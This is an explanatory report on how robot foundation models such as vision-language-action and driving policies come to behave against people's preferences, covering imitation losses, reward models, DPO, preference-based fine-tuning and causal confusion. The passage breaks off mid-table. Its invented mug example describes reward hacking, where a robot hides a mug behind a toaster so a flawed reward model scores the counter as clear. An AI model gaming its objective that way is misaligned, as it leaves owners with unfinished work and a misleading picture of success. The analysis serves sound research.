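# Why robot foundation models drift from human preferences

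## How robot foundation models are trained and what counts as a departure from preferences

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that engineers pretrain on data from many robots, tasks or drives and then adapt to particular uses, such as folding laundry or planning a car's path through an intersection. Most current ones are vision-language-action models (VLAs). To make a VLA, engineers take a vision-language model, which already relates images to text from the web, and train it further to output motor commands. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviews 89 works on the approach, which is less than four years old. Most recent models have 3 to 7 billion parameters.

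A robot foundation model learns to copy what a human operator did, to match a recorded drive, or to raise a score. People near the robot want something different or additional, such as clean dishes with none broken, or a short trip that frightens nobody. Drift from human preferences is the difference between how a model behaves and what people want from it. It does not have to develop over time, because a policy can be far from anyone's preferences on its first day of use.

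### What goes in and what comes out

A policy maps observations, and often an instruction, to actions. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy from the company Physical Intelligence that controls robot arms. It takes in recent images from several cameras, the robot's current joint positions, and a prompt such as "clean up the kitchen". It outputs an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future commands for the joints or the gripper. The robot often executes only the early part of a chunk before the model computes the next. A vision-language model of about 4 billion parameters processes the images and text, and an "action expert" of 860 million parameters turns the result into movement.

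Google DeepMind's models have much the same inputs and outputs. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) gives a sample instruction for a humanoid: "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf." A separate reasoning model plans the steps of longer jobs and passes each one to the VLA. In November, the company announced a successor, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as DeepMind's most capable VLA. Older models remain in use. Engineers still commonly fine-tune π0.5, a model from April 2025, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026).

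For a car, the closest counterpart is Alpamayo 2 Super, a 34-billion-parameter model whose weights NVIDIA (2026) released in August. It takes video from cameras all round the vehicle, the car's recent motion, and optional text such as a navigation command. Its main outputs are a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds, made up of 64 waypoints a tenth of a second apart, and a written explanation of the manoeuvre. Alpamayo 2 Super runs in the cloud as a teacher rather than driving the car itself. Developers train smaller models on its outputs for use on board, so any behaviour it learns in training may pass to those models.

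A policy with weights $\theta$ assigns probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid o, c)$ to an action chunk $a$, given an observation $o$ and a task description $c$. A rollout $\tau$ is the sensor record of one complete execution of a task.

### Copying demonstrations

Training usually begins with behaviour cloning. People operate the robot, or drive the car, and the dataset $D$ stores what the sensors recorded next to what the person did. The loss is

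$$L_{\mathrm{BC}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(o,c,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, c)\big].$$

If the policy gives probability 0.5 to the action the person chose, that example adds about 0.7 to the loss; at probability 0.05, it adds about 3. Training adjusts the policy's weights to lower the average loss.

Continuous movements need a variant of this loss. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that Alpamayo is trained with the ordinary loss for its written reasoning and with flow matching for its action expert. Flow matching blends random noise $\epsilon$ with the recorded action $a$ to get $z_s = (1-s)\epsilon + s\,a$ for a random fraction $s$, and trains the network to predict $a - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the action. At run time, the expert starts from fresh noise and follows its predicted directions to an action in a few steps. The training maximises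 an approximate lower bound on the log-likelihood of the recorded action, so the aim is still to make that action probable.

With enough data and capacity, a policy that minimised this loss would reproduce the demonstrators' habits at the same frequencies. If seven in ten operators lift a mug by the rim, the policy would lift it by the rim seven times in ten, whatever the mug's owner would choose. The loss also has no term for consequences, so a one-centimetre error beside a wine glass can increase the loss by the same amount as one in open air.

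Ai and colleagues warn that naive training on demonstrations of mixed strategy and quality yields a model that averages the strategies and does none of them well. To address this, they have human annotators score each episode's quality from 1 to 5 and mark the segments that contain mistakes. They include these labels in the prompt during training, and at run time the operator asks for high quality and no mistakes. The loss stays the same, but the labels separate good examples from bad ones.

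Behaviour cloning also tests the policy only on situations that the demonstrators reached. For driving, NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* distinguishes open-loop training, which compares one round of actions with a recording, from closed-loop training, in which the model drives in a simulator. In the simulator, each braking or steering choice changes what happens next, and small errors can compound as they do on a road.

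### Learning from rewards and comparisons

The next stage trains the policy on a measure of how good its behaviour was. Engineers may write that measure by hand or learn it from people. The PDM Score for driving plans is written by hand and combines collisions, drivable area, progress, time to collision and comfort. Tian's *Towards Safe and Aligned Embodied AI* describes the learned approach in five steps: clone demonstrations, sample several behaviours from the resulting policy, ask people which they prefer, fit a reward function to their answers, and train the policy to increase that reward.

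The fourth step needs an account of how comparisons relate to rewards, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If $r(\tau)$ is the reward of a rollout, the probability that a person picks $\tau_A$ over $\tau_B$ is

$$P(\tau_A \succ \tau_B \mid c) = \frac{e^{r(\tau_A)}}{e^{r(\tau_A)} + e^{r(\tau_B)}} = \sigma\big(r(\tau_A) - r(\tau_B)\big),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Equal rewards predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that people choose the better rollout 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Engineers fit the reward model by making the recorded choices as probable as possible.

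The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding ten to every reward changes nothing. It also means that the model estimates how much better one rollout is from how consistently people choose it. If everyone prefers the slightly neater of two folded towels, and everyone prefers a rollout that kept a plate intact to one that broke it, the model fits similar reward gaps to both pairs. A reward model trained this way can rank every rollout correctly and still give the wrong relative weight to folding neatly and not breaking plates.

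A learned reward is accurate, at best, near the behaviour that people compared. Engineers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This is the KL-regularised objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[r(\tau)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)}\right].$$

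The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part, and $\beta$ sets the price of parting. The solution has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

Take each outcome's starting probability, multiply it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescale so that everything sums to one. To see why this is the maximum, substitute $r(\tau) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(\tau)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)\big) + \beta\log Z$ into the objective. It becomes $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. (The formula is exact when the policy's choice fixes the outcome. Where luck plays a part, training can reweight the actions but not the luck.)

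This example uses made-up numbers to show the effect of the multiplication. A robot is told to put a mug in the sink, and a reward model scores the result from a camera image of the counter. Once in a thousand tries, the robot pushes the mug behind the toaster, and the reward model wrongly gives the empty counter an excellent score.

| Outcome | Starting probability | Reward | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 0.25 |
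|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the mug down gently in the sink | 20% | 1 | 39.9% | 6.3% |
| Drops the mug into the sink | 79.9% | 0 | 58.6% | 0.5% |
| Hides the mug behind the toaster | 0.1% | 3 | 1.5% | 93.3% |

With a strong penalty, training helps, as the probability of gentle placement doubles and the hidden mug stays rare. With a weak penalty, the average reward climbs from 0.2 to about 2.9, but the mug almost never reaches the sink. Both columns use the same reward model and differ only in the strength of the penalty. An outcome with a starting probability of exactly zero would stay at zero under either setting, so the habits from behaviour cloning still matter after this stage.

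Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same solution without a separate reward model. Turn the closed form round, and the reward becomes $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant. Put that into the Bradley-Terry formula and the constant cancels. What remains is a loss on pairs of actions, $a^+$ preferred and $a^-$ not, from the same observation:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid o,c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^+\mid o,c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid o,c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^-\mid o,c)}\right)\right].$$

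At the start, the two policies are identical and every pair contributes $\log 2$ to the loss. The loss falls as the preferred action becomes more likely relative to the other one. Because the loss depends only on this relative change, it can also fall when both actions become less likely, as long as the worse action's probability falls proportionally more. The lost probability then goes to actions that nobody compared.

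DPO is practical for robots because it avoids the many trials, in a simulator or on hardware, that reinforcement learning needs. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses DPO when no simulator is available and real trials cost too much. The comparisons are still slow to collect. In the paper's hardware experiments, collecting 200 preference rankings for a single task took about a day.

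### Choosing at run time

Engineers can also leave the weights alone and filter the policy's output. In best-of-N, the policy samples $N$ candidate actions, a verifier scores what it expects to follow from each, and the robot executes the winner:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a^i \in \{a^1,\dots,a^N\}} \mathbb{E}\big[R(o_{t:t+H};c)\mid o_t, a^i\big], \qquad a^i \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o_t, c).$$

The verifier $R$ may be a reward model or a simulator. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) reports that Alpamayo 1 generates a single trajectory by default and that a user can raise the number with one setting. *AlpaSafe* (2026) proposes choosing among a driving model's trajectories by their risk.

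The robot with the mug would have the same problem here, because searching more candidates finds both better actions and bad actions that the verifier scores more highly. If one sample in a thousand hides the mug and the verifier has the same error as the reward model, a hidden mug will appear among ten candidates about 1% of the time and among a thousand candidates about 63% of the time. Whenever it appears, it will get the highest score and be selected.

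### Preferences, and whose they are

In this report, a preference is a person's ordering of rollouts of the same task. For any two rollouts, the person ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) use the word this way in *Position*, where they derive the ordering from the 0-to-100 scores that human evaluators gave robot rollouts. A person can have a preference in this sense without being able to write it down or having thought of it before watching the robot.

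A preference ordering belongs to a particular person or group, and a robot usually has several of these to answer to. The user gives the instruction. The owner, who may be a landlord or a taxi company, pays for the robot and for any damage. Bystanders, such as a guest in the kitchen or a cyclist beside the car, did not ask for the robot. A regulator is responsible for all of these people and looks at thousands of rollouts, while a passenger sees only one.

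Their orderings conflict mainly because the same behaviour benefits some people and harms or endangers others. When a car edges past a pedestrian, the passenger saves a few seconds and the pedestrian bears the risk. People also see different parts of the same rollout. The user who comes home to a tidy room did not see the arm swing past the baby. Some people also apply strict rules instead of weighing trade-offs. Under a rule that cars must stop fully at a stop sign, every rollout that breaks the rule ranks below every rollout that keeps it, however late the passenger arrives. Older control engineering treated such rules as constraints. In the form Tian's talk describes, the controller maximises the task reward subject to the robot staying in a safe set with at least a required probability. A single learned reward does not represent the constraint separately.

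Pooling several people's comparisons does not always produce a consistent ranking. Suppose three housemates rank three ways of tidying the living room, from best to worst, as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no ranking agrees with all three majorities. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of their comparisons gives A, B and C the same reward, even though every housemate prefers some options to others. In less symmetrical cases, the fitted reward leans towards the preferences of whoever supplied the most comparisons.

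A proxy objective is the quantity that training or selection optimises in place of what people want. It may be likeness to demonstrations, a hand-written score or a learned reward. Tian and colleagues used the word "proxy" for imitation in their 2024 paper. A proxy is misspecified relative to a person if it ranks some behaviours differently from that person, including by scoring two behaviours equally when the person clearly prefers one. The same driving score can therefore match a passenger's preferences but be misspecified for a pedestrian. Reward hacking is raising the proxy score without a matching gain, or with a loss, in what the score was meant to measure. The mug behind the toaster is an example. A misspecified score can remain harmless for years, because reward hacking occurs only when something optimises the score strongly enough to exploit the error.

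### Four faults behind one bad rollout

When a robot does something that people dislike, there are at least four possible explanations, and they call for different repairs.

The objective may rank behaviours wrongly. For example, a score based on how clear the counter looks ranks a robot that has hidden a mug above one that is still moving it to the sink.

The training objective may omit something people care about. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that the company Figure graded towel folding by whether the four corners were within about an inch of each other in at most three minutes. This is a sensible test of folding, but as a training reward it would give full marks even if the robot had dragged the towel across a dirty floor. A reward that omits something scores two outcomes equally if they differ only in that respect. It ranks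 the worse outcome higher when the omitted thing gets in the way of earning points, for instance if dragging the towel is quicker than lifting it.

The objective may be right about everything in the training data and still leave several policies equally good. If the dirty mugs in every demonstration happened to be blue and the clean ones white, a policy that loads dirty mugs into the dishwasher would have the same loss as one that loads blue mugs. The two would act differently in the first home with a clean blue mug, which only the second policy would load. This can be called underdetermination, and it is not unusual. Kadam and Parsa report that policies trained on long histories of observations can rely on cues that do not cause the correct action.

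A robot may also fail to do what people want because its policy is not competent. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports that in DeepMind's own tests of Gemini Robotics 2, a humanoid succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb, 36% at screwing one in, and 32% at a task with a dustpan. Lack of skill is enough to explain these failures. A score that ranks a bulb in its socket above a bulb on the floor matches what people want, but the robot can't yet reliably get the bulb into the socket.

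Wrong ranking, omission and underdetermination are failures of the objective, but incompetence is not. If training worked perfectly and the policy reached the best available score, incompetence relative to that score would disappear. A wrong ranking would do its full damage, because the policy would find the mistaken maximum every time. The objective would still leave out whatever it had omitted, and the tied policies would still have equal scores. Making robots more capable would therefore fix failures of incompetence, like the dustpan, but not failures of the objective, like the toaster.

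Figure's results show how pretraining can improve a robot's competence. The company reports that it trained two policies with the same architecture and task data, then graded them by the same rules in 30 homes that were new to both. The policy that started from random weights succeeded in 9% of trials, while the one pretrained on a large dataset of human behaviour succeeded in 56%. Because the definition of success stayed the same, the improvement did not come from a better specification of what people want.

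A single video, however, may not be enough to tell the four faults apart. A robot that crushes a bag of chips may be clumsy, or it may be copying people who did not mind crushed chips. One rollout can also involve two faults. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy show a robot spilling some nuts as it pours them from a cup onto a plate. The spill looks like clumsiness, but two of the reward models they tested also kept raising their scores as the nuts missed the plate, so training on either model's scores would not have taught the robot to pour.

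Changing one thing at a time helps distinguish a lack of skill from copied behaviour. If a different controller succeeds under the same success criterion, the first one probably lacked competence. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* describes such a case in a simulated household competition, where an agent built on GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, solved some tasks that the trained robot policy could not. The team handed 14 tasks over to the agent. If the same policy behaves well when prompted for high quality, as the labels in π0.7 allow, it already had the skill, and its default behaviour came from the behaviour it was trained to copy.

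Underdetermination is the hardest to identify, because nothing looks wrong until the scene changes. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. Those scores rule out general clumsiness, but they can't establish whether the policy learned a cue that no longer held in the new scene, or learned the right cue and could no longer detect it.

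## Copying many demonstrators: the bag of chips

A policy trained on many people's demonstrations learns all of their habits, including ones that its user dislikes. In 2024, Tian and colleagues trained a diffusion policy on 100 demonstrations in which teleoperators steered a robot arm to pick up a bag of chips in several ways. A diffusion policy, like a flow-matching model, turns random noise into a planned motion. The robot could lift the bag, but it often squeezed the middle. Its user wanted it to hold the bag by the edges so that the chips stayed whole, and approved of only 40% of its grasps.

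### How a low imitation loss permits the wrong grasp

Take some invented numbers. Half the demonstrators grasp the bag 10 cm to the left of its centre and half grasp it 10 cm to the right. Both spots are near an edge, and nobody touches the middle. The simplest kind of policy outputs a single position $a$ for each camera image, and training minimises the average squared distance to the demonstrated positions:

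$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a+10)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-10)^2 = a^2 + 100.$$

This is lowest at $a = 0$, the middle of the bag, where the loss is 100. Copying either group exactly would give a loss of 200. So the policy with the lowest loss squeezes the bag in the middle, where every demonstrator avoided squeezing it. Squared error is always lowest at the mean of the demonstrated actions, and the mean of two good actions can be a bad one. *MARS Policy* (2026) notes that policies of this kind sometimes hit obstacles because they average passing on the left with passing on the right, and so drive straight ahead.

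A policy that models the whole distribution of demonstrated actions can avoid this. It can give high probability to both edges and almost none to the middle. But it also repeats each habit at the demonstrators' frequency, like the policy that lifts mugs by the rim seven times in ten, and the loss holds it there. Suppose that 70% of the demonstrations are middle grasps and 30% are edge grasps, and let $q$ be the probability that the policy grasps the middle. The behaviour-cloning loss is

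$$-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$, with a value of about 0.61. A policy that squeezed the middle only 5% of the time would please the user far more, yet its loss would be about 2.11. If training started from that policy, it would move it back towards 70%.

In *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025) show that, in general, maximising the likelihood of the demonstrated actions is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the demonstrators' policy and the robot's, with each behaviour weighted by its share of the data. They focus mostly on rare behaviours that matter, such as steering round an obstacle in a dataset that mainly shows the arm reaching for a goal. The bag of chips is a simpler case because the common behaviour is the unwanted one.

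Real policies follow this arithmetic less closely than expected. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) compared policies trained on squared error with generative policies of the same architecture on 28 benchmarks, and found similar success on most of them. Replacing the generative policy's sampled action with the average of 64 samples lowered the score only from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. Averaging should have lowered the score far more if the policy had learned two distinct routes round the block. The sampled actions formed a single cluster even where going left and going right were equally good. Harmful averaging is a real risk of squared error, but it rarely shows up on these benchmarks.

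A policy may also fail to match the frequencies in its demonstrations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, trained ten diffusion policies on Push-T and paired each demonstration with its mirror image, so that clockwise and anticlockwise pushes appeared equally often in every training batch. On average, 97.6% of a policy's rollouts still went in one direction, and the direction depended on the training run's random seed. The loss did not require this bias, since a reference model they computed directly from the demonstrations split its pushes about evenly. They attribute the bias to how training pairs actions with random noise. Nearly identical noisy inputs can have opposite targets, so the network learns a blurred response, and small chance differences in training tip it toward one direction.

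Their remedy matches each action with nearby noise during training, and it raised the share of rollouts that went in the rarer direction from 2.4% to 35%. For the owner of the chips, this would restore a mix of grasps but wouldn't make the robot favour the edges. Without the remedy, two training runs on the same dataset, split evenly between middle and edge grasps, could produce one robot that crushes almost every bag and another that crushes almost none.

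### From ranked videos to a new policy

Tian and colleagues call their fix Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL). It first records videos of the trained policy running from many starting arrangements. The user then ranks some of these videos in groups of three. The researchers collected 20 rankings for each hardware task.

The next step uses the rankings to fine-tune a vision encoder, which is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. An encoder trained on general images may give almost the same numbers to a gripper at the edge of a bag and a gripper at its middle, because most of the picture is the same. RAPL takes the user's favourite video in each group, $i$, and compares the other two with it. If the user ranked $j$ above $k$, the encoder should place $j$ closer to $i$ than $k$. The probability of the user's ranking has the Bradley-Terry form, with distances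 in place of rewards:

$$P(j \text{ closer to } i \text{ than } k) = \frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)} + e^{-d(i,k)}}.$$

Training adjusts the encoder to make the user's rankings as probable as possible.

The distance $d$ comes from optimal transport. Each frame of a video has an equal share of weight, and optimal transport moves the weight from one video's frames onto the other's. It chooses the moves that minimize a total, to which each move adds more when the two frames' encodings differ more. RAPL's reward for a rollout is minus this minimum total, measured against a video that the user liked.

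The encoder has to change before the reward is useful, as another invented example shows. The liked video has three frames, in which the arm approaches, grips an edge and lifts. A rollout with a middle grasp also has three frames. Under the general encoder, they differ from the matching frames of the liked video by 0, 0.1 and 0.05, an average of 0.05. A rollout with an edge grasp, recorded on another day in slightly different light, might also differ by 0.05 on average, and the two rollouts would then earn the same reward. After fine-tuning, the differences for the middle grasp might be 0, 0.9 and 0.6, an average of 0.5, while the average for the edge grasp stays at 0.05, so the edge grasp earns a higher reward.

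The transport cost ignores the order of the frames, so a video played backwards would earn the same total reward. That hardly matters for a grasp, but the reward could fail to capture a preference about which step comes first.

RAPL then uses the reward to rank more of the policy's own rollouts, producing 200 synthetic rankings without human labeling. DPO fine-tunes the policy on those rankings.

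Ordinary preference learning uses human labels to learn what matters in an image and how to score it at the same time, while RAPL uses them only to train the encoder. In simulation, a programmed "human" with a known reward supplied the rankings. With 150 triplets, policies trained using RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time at pushing objects together to a goal, while the alternatives mostly stayed at or below about 10%. The encodings from an ordinary reward model depended heavily on irrelevant parts of the image, such as the robot's arm and the background. RAPL's reward was still far from perfect, as its average rank correlation with the true reward on that task was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

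### What changed on the robot

The hardware experiments covered the bag, a cup of water and a fork. For each task, the researchers tried 15 random arrangements of the scene, and the user graded each execution as good or bad. The table gives the share graded good.

| Task | What the user wanted | Original policy | RAPL, 20 rankings | DPO on 100 hand-labelled rankings | Ordinary reward model, 20 rankings | Ordinary reward model, 60 rankings |
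|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | Lift it by the handle, without touching the inside | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Fork | Hold the handle and place it gently in a bowl | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Bag of chips | Hold it by the edges | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With 20 human rankings, RAPL has the same average score, 0.67, as the method that uses 100 hand-labelled rankings, so the paper claims a fivefold saving in human labels. At the researchers' pace of about 200 rankings a day, 20 take a tenth of a day and 100 take half a day. The saving would matter more across a household robot's hundreds of tasks than on this one.

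Each task had only 15 trials. The cup improved from 3 good executions to 12, which is unlikely to be luck, but the bag's improvement from 6 to 10 or 11 could easily be. Still, the ordinary reward model failed to improve the bag with either 20 or 60 rankings, which suggests that the encoder step helped. Even after the repair, the user disapproved of roughly three in ten bag grasps.

The scores also depend on how the robot chose its actions. For each arrangement, it sampled 100 motion plans, grouped them into four typical ones and executed the most likely. A policy that gives 70% probability to a middle grasp in some arrangement will therefore squeeze the middle there every time. The rule can also hide less likely grasps that would sometimes appear if the robot sampled a single plan at random, so a good score does not establish that the fine-tuned policy has stopped proposing middle grasps.

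### Learning from corrections

RAPL needs a person to compare finished videos, whereas *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses feedback that people give while the robot is working. An operator watches the robot and takes over when it gets into trouble. The paper's method, HAPO, labels the ten steps before each takeover as undesirable and the operator's corrections as desirable.

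DPO requires pairs of actions from the same observation, which are hard to collect on a real robot because nobody can return a knocked-over stack to exactly the state it was in before the mistake. HAPO instead uses a loss that requires only a good or bad label for each action, and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. It gives extra weight to corrections that the policy predicts badly and to undesirable actions close to what the policy still does.

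The researchers started from OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, and collected 50 supervised rollouts for each of four simulated tasks. HAPO raised average success from 40.5% to 48%. Behaviour cloning on the demonstrations and supervised rollouts together gave 39%, slightly below the starting model. On a real robot that had to fit a square piece onto a stick, HAPO raised success from 65% to 85%, or from 13 to 17 of 20 trials. With the stick in new positions, HAPO raised success from 25% to 55%.

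All of these figures measure whether the robot completed the task. An operator who takes over only when the robot is about to drop the bag would never correct a firm squeeze in the middle, so HAPO would have no correction to learn from. An operator who takes over at the first crunch would supply that correction, though perhaps too late. In the real experiment, the demonstrations ran at 20 actions per second, so ten steps cover half a second. The arm may have been heading for the middle of the bag well before that, and HAPO would not mark those movements as undesirable.

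### Would better demonstrations be enough?

One could reply that careful data collection would have prevented the problem these methods repair, because a policy trained without bad demonstrations has only good ones to copy.

The evidence for this is good if the goal is task success. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) train a policy on all the demonstrations, let it act, and train a classifier to tell its successes from its failures. They then use the classifier to filter the original demonstrations. A policy trained on the remaining ones succeeds 15 to 35 percentage points more often. Other researchers estimate each demonstration's influence, meaning how a trained policy would change if that demonstration counted for more or less. *CUPID* (2025) uses such estimates to remove poor or misleading demonstrations recorded on a real arm, and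 *Quality over Quantity* (2026) reports beating earlier selection methods by up to 30.0% in real-robot success. Even a crude criterion can help. *Learning from the Best* (2026) ranks demonstrations by how smooth the movement is, and reports 16% higher success on the Transport benchmark task after keeping 50 of 300.

None of these filters would reliably remove the middle grasp. Squeezing a bag in the middle can be smooth, it gets the bag off the table, and it may well be more dependable than pinching an edge. If so, a filter based on success would discard the edge grasps first, and the robot would crush more bags than before. *TUCO* (2026) reviews more criteria, including the consistency of the demonstrations, the compatibility of the demonstrators and the effect on the policy's return, but a habit that the user hates can do well on all of them.

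A filter could select for the user's preference directly. In the invented dataset, where 70% of the grasps are in the middle, it would keep only the 30% at the edge, which this user prefers. Behaviour cloning on those recordings should work, because the most common behaviour would then be the preferred one, so the objection is partly right. But somebody would have to know the preference before training and sort the recordings by it, and the filtered data would be wrong for anyone with a different preference.

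Users could also record their own demonstrations. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a study in which people, including older adults, steered a robot arm to open a microwave. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the VLA π0.5 for each participant, once on all of that person's demonstrations and once on a selected 60%. Training on one person's demonstrations removes the mixture of strangers' habits, but it requires new recordings and a new training run for each user and task. It also assumes that people can demonstrate what they want. Someone who struggles with the joystick-like controller may pull the door jerkily even though they want a gentle pull. The same person could easily pick the gentler of two videos, which is the only kind of input RAPL needs from them.

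The clearest evidence against relying on good demonstrations alone comes from *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026). A robot can often do a task in several acceptable ways. For example, it can grasp a mug near the rim or near the base, and the right choice depends on the user and the situation. Hong, Peng and colleagues trained a policy to obey short phrases such as "grasp low", then fine-tuned it on new tasks. The new demonstrations showed both styles in equal numbers but were not labeled by style.

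On a real arm, the fine-tuned policy followed the requested style in 52.5% of trials, about the rate expected by chance with two styles. In simulation, the policy followed the requested style on two new tasks 80% and 88% of the time before fine-tuning, although it often failed at the task itself. Fine-tuning with plain task instructions reduced those rates to 52% and 50%. Every demonstration was a valid way to do the job, so a quality filter would have removed none of them.

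Labelling the demonstrations by style helped. Hong and colleagues trained the same model to recognise the style of a recorded demonstration, let it label the new recordings, and added its labels to the instructions during fine-tuning. On the real arm, the policy then followed the requested style in 92.5% of trials, with similar task success. For the bag of chips, this suggests keeping both kinds of grasp in the data, labelling them, and letting each user ask for a grasp at the edges or the middle.

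That works only for preferences that someone has named in advance and some demonstrator has acted out. *TacStyle* (2026) studies preferences that vary continuously, such as how hard a robot should press while wiping a surface, for which a choice between two phrases is too coarse. Naming a preference is not always enough either. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a simulated benchmark that scores task completion and preference satisfaction separately, with 37 preferences such as avoiding part of a table or turning a mug's handle outward. Current VLAs struggled to follow these requests without extra training. Fine-tuning on matching demonstrations let the policies learn the preferences, but they still had difficulty when preferences conflicted.

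RAPL suits a preference that a user recognises on sight but can't easily put into words. But unlike a phrase in the instruction, it stores the preference in the policy's weights. A second user with the opposite taste would need new rankings and another round of fine-tuning, and the resulting policy would be wrong for the first user. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) adapts VLAs to recognise a particular person's belongings, and lists conflicting preferences among people who share a robot's surroundings as a problem for future work.

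## Learning the wrong cue from demonstrations: braking and restarting in driving

The robot with the bag of chips copied a habit its demonstrators had. Imitation can also go wrong when every demonstration is good, because a recording shows what the driver did but not what the driver was reacting to.

Causal confusion occurs when a policy predicts an action from something that accompanies it rather than from its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two copies of a network trained on the same driving data. One copy gets the full camera image, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the other gets the image with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training loss. On the road, the masked copy brakes for pedestrians, but the other doesn't because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

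### Why an extra input can lower the loss and worsen the driving

Drivers hold the brake for seconds at a time, so if the light is on in one frame, the driver is almost certainly still braking in the next. That makes the light an excellent predictor. Adding it to the inputs also can't raise the lowest achievable behaviour-cloning loss, since the network could always ignore it. If $a$ is the driver's action, $x$ the view of the road and $h$ the extra input, that lowest loss is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the action remains once the inputs are known:

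$$H(a \mid x, h) \le H(a \mid x).$$

The inequality holds equally for new recordings of the same driver, so testing on held-out data doesn't reveal the fault.

In the recordings, the driver braked when a pedestrian appeared, and then the light came on. When the policy takes over, the light comes on only if the policy brakes, and the policy brakes only if the light is on, so a car that is moving with the light off never brakes. De Haan and colleagues distinguish $p(a \mid h)$, how often the driver brakes when the light is on, from $p(a \mid do(h))$, how often the driver would brake if somebody switched the light on by hand. The first is close to 1, while the second is no higher than the driver's usual rate of braking. Behaviour cloning estimates the first, but a policy whose actions affect its inputs needs the second.

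The effect also appeared in five simulated tasks when the previous action was added to the input. Policies that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as policies that didn't, or never matched them. In the video game Pong, where the previous action was shown as a small number on the screen, the policy that saw the number had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations but a worse score in the game than the policy that didn't.

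### The driving experiment

For driving, de Haan and colleagues cite results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). Wang and colleagues recorded 2.5 million frames of the computer game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's navigation system as the expert driver. They added random noise to its actions every 30 seconds so that the data would include recoveries from errors. They then tested policies at eight new locations, doing ten runs at each, with about ten minutes of game time per run. If the car got stuck or stopped for 30 seconds, the game's own driver took over, which counted as an intervention.

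Two of the policies had the same architecture and received overhead images. One also received the car's past positions.

| Measure | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation loss on held-out recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Average distance between interventions | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

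The policy with history predicted the expert better but drove about half as far between interventions. The number of collisions varied too much for that result to be convincing alone, but the policy without history did better on all three driving measures. Some of the interventions were presumably for cars that stopped and failed to start again.

### Copying the last action

Past positions and images reveal what the car was just doing. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe how the policy often works out the previous action from this history and repeats it, which they call the copycat problem.

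An invented recording of 60 frames shows why this is so tempting a solution. The driver is already moving before frame 1.

| Frames | What happens | Driver's action | Copy of the previous action | Correct copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
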